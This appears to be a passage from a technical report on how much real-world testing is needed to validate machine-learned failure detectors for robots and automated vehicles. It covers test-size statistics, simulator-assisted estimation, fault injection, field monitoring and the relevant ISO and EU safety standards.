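1. **Reconstruct the scene.** Engineers place the cones, lanes and traffic in a simulator using the car's recordings, then run the original software. If the simulated car stays out of the closed lane, the reconstruction lacks something that mattered.
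2. **Find the error.** The car's logs should show whether it recognised the construction zone. If it did, retraining the detector is unlikely to help, and the engineers need to change how the car ranks hazards.
3. **Vary the scene.** The simulator changes the spacing of the cones, the lighting, the traffic and whatever other hazard the car was avoiding. Some versions should contain harmless cones beside an open lane.
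4. **Retrain or reprogram.** The labels should record whether the lane was closed, not whether the car hit something, since none of the real cars did.
5. **Retest.** The new software has to handle the original scene, variations that the engineers kept out of training, and ordinary drives. Otherwise, a car that stops at every cone would pass.

In a simple replay of recorded traffic, other road users can only repeat their original paths. If the new software brakes where the old software did not, a recorded car behind may drive straight through the simulated one. The simulation therefore needs models of how other road users would react, and these models can be wrong.

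The main limitation is that all the variations stay close to one incident. A thousand versions of the Bay Area cones might not teach a car to recognise a ramp closure sign in Phoenix or police officers slowing traffic. Learning theory predicts this failure to generalise when synthetic failures lack variety.

*Fail2Progress* (2025) tested a similar loop on robots that move and arrange objects. These robots plan with a model that predicts how each skill, such as pushing or lifting, will change the scene. When a real attempt fails, the method generates many simulated scenes that resemble the failure, runs the skill in them and fine-tunes the model on the results.

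The method chooses the scenes with Stein variational inference, which adjusts a whole set of candidates at once. Each adjustment moves the candidates towards scenes that better fit the observed failure, and also pushes them away from each other so that they don't all end up as the same scene. The resulting scenes are still close to a failure that has already happened.

*Fail2Progress* tested its method on carrying several objects at once, organising a cramped shelf and arranging objects on a table, both in simulation and on a real robot. Fine-tuning on the targeted scenes helped the robot recover from failures and avoid new ones, and worked better than several other ways of choosing the data. This improved the robot's planning, but the paper did not test whether training a detector on the same scenes would improve its alarms.

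## Validation: how much real testing a safety claim needs

After retraining a detector, developers need to know what share of real failures it still misses. A short test can show that a detector is bad, but showing that one is good takes many more failures than most of the studies above collected.

### Three hundred failures without a miss

Suppose a detector misses a share m of real failures, and misses are independent. The probability that it catches all n failures in a test is (1 − m)^n. With m = 1%, this probability falls below 5% when n reaches 299. If a detector catches all 299 failures in a test, its developers can therefore claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

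If a detector misses none of the n failures in a test, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. If it misses some, the same claim requires a larger test.

| Misses in the test | Failures needed to claim a miss rate below 5% | Failures needed to claim a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Warehouses typically need a recall of 0.95, according to Mitash and colleagues, which means a miss rate below 5%. Santhosh and colleagues tested their reel monitor on 36 failures, too few to establish a miss rate that low, even if the monitor had caught them all.

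These are minimum sizes. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would still have a 78% chance of missing at least one of 299 failures. A larger test that allows a few misses is therefore better. Developers have to fix the test size and the number of allowed misses in advance, or they could keep testing until the result happened to look good.

Natural failures are slow to collect. If one in 1,000 runs fails and each run lasts 30 seconds, collecting 299 failures takes about 2,500 hours of robot time. Normal runs are much faster to collect. At this failure rate, half the alarms are true if the false alarm rate is about 0.09% per run. Confirming that rate takes roughly 3,300 normal runs, or about 28 hours.

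The count also restarts when the software changes. If developers add the missed failures to the training data, catching those same failures in a retest proves little. A change elsewhere in the system can matter too, as when a new prediction model made Waymo's cars drive past school buses they had detected.

### Which failures the sample contains

The 3/n rule assumes that the test failures are independent and come from the same mix as the failures the detector meets in use. Either assumption can be wrong without the score showing it.

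Ten reels dropped in one afternoon are not independent tests, because they share a camera position, lighting and perhaps a badly adjusted gripper. Suppose 300 failures come from 30 sessions of ten, and the outcomes of any two failures in the same session have a correlation of 0.3. The 300 failures then carry about as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 81 independent ones. If the detector missed none of them, the test would support an upper limit on the miss rate of about 3.7%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent failures would support.

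The mix of failure types matters even more. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of reels that fall in full view and 40% of early releases. In a test with 270 visible falls and 30 early releases, it misses 4.9% of failures on average. If failures in use are split evenly between the two types, it misses 20.5%. Developers who know the real mix can correct for this by weighting each type's miss rate, but 30 failures are too few to estimate that rate precisely. Even if the monitor misses none of the 30, the upper limit on its miss rate for that type is about 10%.

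Weighting cannot correct for a failure type that is absent from the test. If that type makes up 2% of failures in use, the detector could miss all of them, which would raise a 1% upper limit on the miss rate to about 3%. If nobody has seen the type yet, its share of failures is also unknown.

If a detector catches all 10,000 manufactured failures in a test, the result supports an upper limit of 0.03% on its miss rate, but only for failures from that generator. To apply that limit to natural failures, developers need evidence of how the manufactured failures relate to natural ones.

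### Stretching real tests with a simulator

One way to get that evidence is to run some tests twice, once on the real machine and once in a simulated copy. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use such pairs to correct the result of a much larger simulated test. Their method, SureSim, estimates how well a robot policy performs. Applied to a detector's accuracy, the basic calculation would be:

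1. Run the detector on many simulated cases and average the results.
2. Run it on a smaller number of real cases, and on a simulated copy of each.
3. Subtract the simulated result from the real one in each pair, and average the differences.
4. Add this average difference to the average from the large simulated test.

Suppose the detector is right in 88% of 5,000 simulated cases. In 50 pairs, each with one simulated and one real case, it is right in 43 of the simulated cases and 39 of the real ones. The average difference is (39 − 43)/50, or −8 percentage points, so the corrected accuracy is 80%.

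The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, but it adds noise of its own, because it is based on only 50 pairs. Let σ² be the variance of a single result, the same for real and simulated cases, and let ρ be the correlation within pairs. With n pairs and N further simulated cases, the standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(2σ²(1 − ρ)/n + σ²/N)

If accuracy is 80% in both settings, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The 50 real tests alone have a standard error of √(0.16/50), or 5.7 percentage points. The table shows what 5,000 simulated cases add. In the last column, the simulator's weight depends on the correlation.

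| Correlation within pairs | Pairs in which real and simulated results differ | Standard error, simulator at full weight | Standard error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3% | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.5 | 16% | 5.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.3 | 22% | 6.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 0 | 32% | 8.0 points | 5.7 points |

With a correlation of 0.9, the 50 pairs are worth about 238 real tests. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only 35, so developers would have done better to ignore the simulator. Even at 0.3, the simulator's results match reality in 78% of pairs, but much of that agreement is chance because the detector is usually right in both settings.

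A tuned weight avoids the loss. The estimate becomes

real average + w × (average of the 5,000 simulated cases − average of the 50 simulated copies)

Setting w = 1 gives the method above, and setting w = 0 uses only the real tests. When the variances are equal and N is large, the best w is close to the correlation. A simulator whose results are uncorrelated with the real ones then gets a weight of zero, so it doesn't make the estimate worse.

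In practice, developers have to estimate the weight from the same few pairs, which can make the result look more certain than it is. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method that tunes its weight, using one simulator setting as "reality" and another as the simulation. Its confidence intervals could become less reliable as simulated cases were added. Choosing the weight on some of the pairs and calculating the estimate on the rest reduces this problem, but leaves less real data for the estimate. SureSim itself keeps the full weight and uses intervals that remain valid for small samples.

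In the hardware experiments, a robot arm picked up and placed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The group made a 3D model of each object from a photograph and matched the simulator's cameras, table and background to the real ones. To reduce noise, they averaged the simulated results over slightly different starting positions. Each estimate used 60 pairs.

For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, reducing the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than a quarter. For a more general policy tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over a fifth. With one of the four positions left out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared.

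The omitted position was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation, and most of the correlation seems to have come from this difference. The simulator did not help predict which objects the robot would handle well from the easier positions. A correlation measured across both easy and hard cases can therefore be misleading as evidence for a narrower claim.

The guarantee also requires the paired and additional cases to come from the same distribution. This condition held only approximately, because the additional objects came from a public library of 3D models that the group filtered for resemblance to the real ones. More simulated cases would not fix a mismatch, and they stop reducing the error much fairly soon. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, even an infinite number would lower the error only from 2.6 to 2.5 points.

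To estimate a detector's recall, developers need pairs of real failures and their simulated copies, but a simulated copy of a failed handover may succeed because the simulated hand keeps hold of the reel. Developers can avoid this by replaying the recorded movements of the robot and reel and simulating only the camera images, although the test then covers only differences in appearance.

The other difficulty is that a good detector rarely misses. If its true miss rate is 1%, there is a 61% chance that it will catch all of 50 real failures. The pairs then can't show whether the simulator reproduces the misses that matter. Pairing helps distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 90%, but supporting a claim of 99% still takes hundreds of real failures.

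### Injecting faults on real hardware

Developers can get real failures faster by causing them. In a fault injection test, they disturb a sensor, a motor or a command on the real machine and record whether the detector responds. Munn and colleagues did this by pushing their humanoid, delaying its signals and adding noise to its sensor readings.

To test the reel handover over a padded table, a program could open the giving hand 50, 100 or 200 milliseconds before the other hand has a firm grip. The exact time of the command is recorded, so testers can measure warning time directly, which is difficult with natural failures. They can also make the fault gradually weaker until the detector misses it, which shows the weakest fault it can detect. That is more informative than a single detection rate, which depends on how severe the chosen faults were.

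Like a simulated test, the real test should include disturbed runs that succeed. If the detector was also trained on injected faults, the test needs faults produced by a different procedure.

Fault injection, like simulation, misses any fault the developers didn't list. It also imitates slowly developing faults poorly. A robot hand that opens on command may produce different force readings from one that slips because its finger pads have worn smooth over six months. Some faults, such as a car's failure to see a pedestrian, are too dangerous to inject under real conditions, so developers have to use dummies and closed tracks.

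### Running silently beside a person or an existing system

In silent running, the detector receives live data from the working machine, but its alarms only go into a log. A human operator or an existing safety system remains in charge. This gives a realistic false alarm rate at little risk, and any failures that occur are natural.

It is hard to find out which failures a detector missed. Suppose 100 failures occur and the operator notices 80 of them. The detector flags 72 of those 80, but only 4 of the 20 that the operator overlooked. Reviewers who check only the operator's reports and the detector's alarms find 84 failures, of which the detector flagged 76. They estimate its recall at 90%, but its true recall is 76%. The estimate is too high because the operator and the detector miss many of the same inconspicuous failures, which the reviewers therefore never count.

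Reviewing a random sample of the runs that neither flagged would correct this, but it takes a lot of work. At one failure per 1,000 runs, the 16 hidden failures are spread over 100,000 runs, so a reviewer would have to watch about 6,000 runs on average to find one. A separate measurement, such as weighing the finished stack of reels, can take less work and does not share the camera's blind spots.

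In a car, the driver can also make a correct alarm look false by braking for the same hazard and preventing the collision. Silent running can't show what would happen if the machine acted on its alarms or an operator heard them. An unnecessary stop on a motorway can cause a crash, and an operator who hears too many alarms may start to ignore them.

### Monitoring after release

The full mix of failures appears only in real use, where a large fleet meets rare ones that no test would. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of automated vehicles feed these failures back into training. They find wrong predictions in the field, correct the labels, retrain the model and release it again. Waymo, for example, uses a critic model to find poor driving in over 100 million autonomous miles, then passes those cases to a simulator for further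 training.

The critic is also a detector, so this loop can leave out whatever the critic misses. Complaints, collisions and random checks by people can reveal some of those cases. Developers also need to keep some of the new failures out of training so that they have recent ones for testing.

Once alarms can stop the machine, true alarms become harder to confirm. If a robot holding a reel responds to an alarm by pausing and adjusting its grip, the reel doesn't fall, and the log looks the same as after a false alarm. In a low-risk task, an operator could let the robot carry on after a small random share of alarms to see whether the failure occurs, but this would be too dangerous with a car approaching a child.

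Another disadvantage of monitoring is that the public takes part in the test. Waymo's recalls show that the same error can affect several cars before the company responds.

### What vehicle standards require

The standards for automated vehicles call for these kinds of evidence, but they do not specify a test that synthetic training data must pass or how many real failures a detector must be tested on.

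The most relevant standard is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, published in June 2022. It covers hazards that arise when no part is broken, for example because a system misinterprets its surroundings. In one of its examples, a false alarm, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. Its examples of safety measures include simulation, long-term driving, monitoring in use, and deliberately introducing conditions that might trigger such errors. A separate series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor.

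ISO 21448 separates known scenarios from unknown ones. According to *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the automotive standards body ASAM, developers have to prove that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown, unsafe ones. Synthetic hazard data mostly helps with known scenarios, because someone usually has to describe a hazard before a program can produce it.

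To find unknown scenarios, developers can search at random in a simulator or drive until something unexpected happens. The companion standard ISO 34502 (2022) has annexes on random testing for this purpose and on checking whether a virtual test platform is good enough. Total simulated distance is a poor measure of such a search, and Li and colleagues criticise validation that counts it instead of checking whether dangerous combinations of conditions occurred.

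ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines an acceptance criterion as the tolerable risk, such as one accident per X kilometres, and a validation target as the result that supports it, such as Y hours without hazardous behaviour. The developer chooses X and Y, because the standard does not set them. By the 3/n rule, a claim of fewer than one hazardous event per 10,000 hours requires 30,000 hours without such an event. That is almost three and a half years of continuous driving for one car, or 300 hours for each of 100 cars. Any event during that time increases the hours required.

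UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, and to support each claim with evidence. Developers would have to justify their use of simulation in that argument, but the standard sets no minimum mileage or maximum miss rate.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), gives guidance on both AI that performs a driving function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it can apply to a hazard detector. It explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Developers instead build a safety argument for each project. The document has separate parts on validating datasets, on virtual and physical testing, and on approving a model again after retraining,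 but no heading mentions synthetic data.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm likewise describe existing standards as high-level guidance. They propose turning the desired properties of a dataset into measurable requirements and tracing each one to a safety goal. For a synthetic dataset, one such requirement could be a minimum recall on natural failures of each type the dataset is meant to cover.

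### Robots and the EU Machinery Regulation

ISO revised its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. Part 1 has detailed methods for measuring a robot's stopping distance and, for one class of robot, the maximum force it can exert. Machine learning and training data do not appear in Part 1's headings or its list of main changes. A learned monitor used as a safety function would instead fall under the general requirements for such functions.

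Part 1 of ISO 10218 also excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. Odinokov and Yavorskiy cite the standard as a basis for their method of deriving synthetic data from hazards, but their kindergarten robot would probably be outside its scope.

The EU Machinery Regulation is binding law that entered into force on 19 July 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. A European Parliament summary gives the application date as 14 January, but TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* agrees with BAuA and adds that there is no transition period. Machines that reach the market up to 19 January 2027 must still meet the old directive.

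The regulation's high-risk list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. According to Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation*, manufacturers can't certify these products themselves and need an independent notified body to assess them. A monitor that stops a robot arm to protect a worker could be on this list, but one that only protects reels from damage probably would not be, because it has no safety function.

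It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a detector that developers train once and then leave unchanged. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* applies the term to AI-based safety systems in general, and Nemko Digital takes a similar view. A narrower reading would cover only systems that keep learning in use, excluding most of the detectors described here.

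The regulation sets no test for synthetic training data either. BAuA expects harmonised standards and national provisions to spell out the regulation's requirements for AI-driven machines. Where those standards give no number, a manufacturer and its notified body will have to agree on how many real failures are enough.
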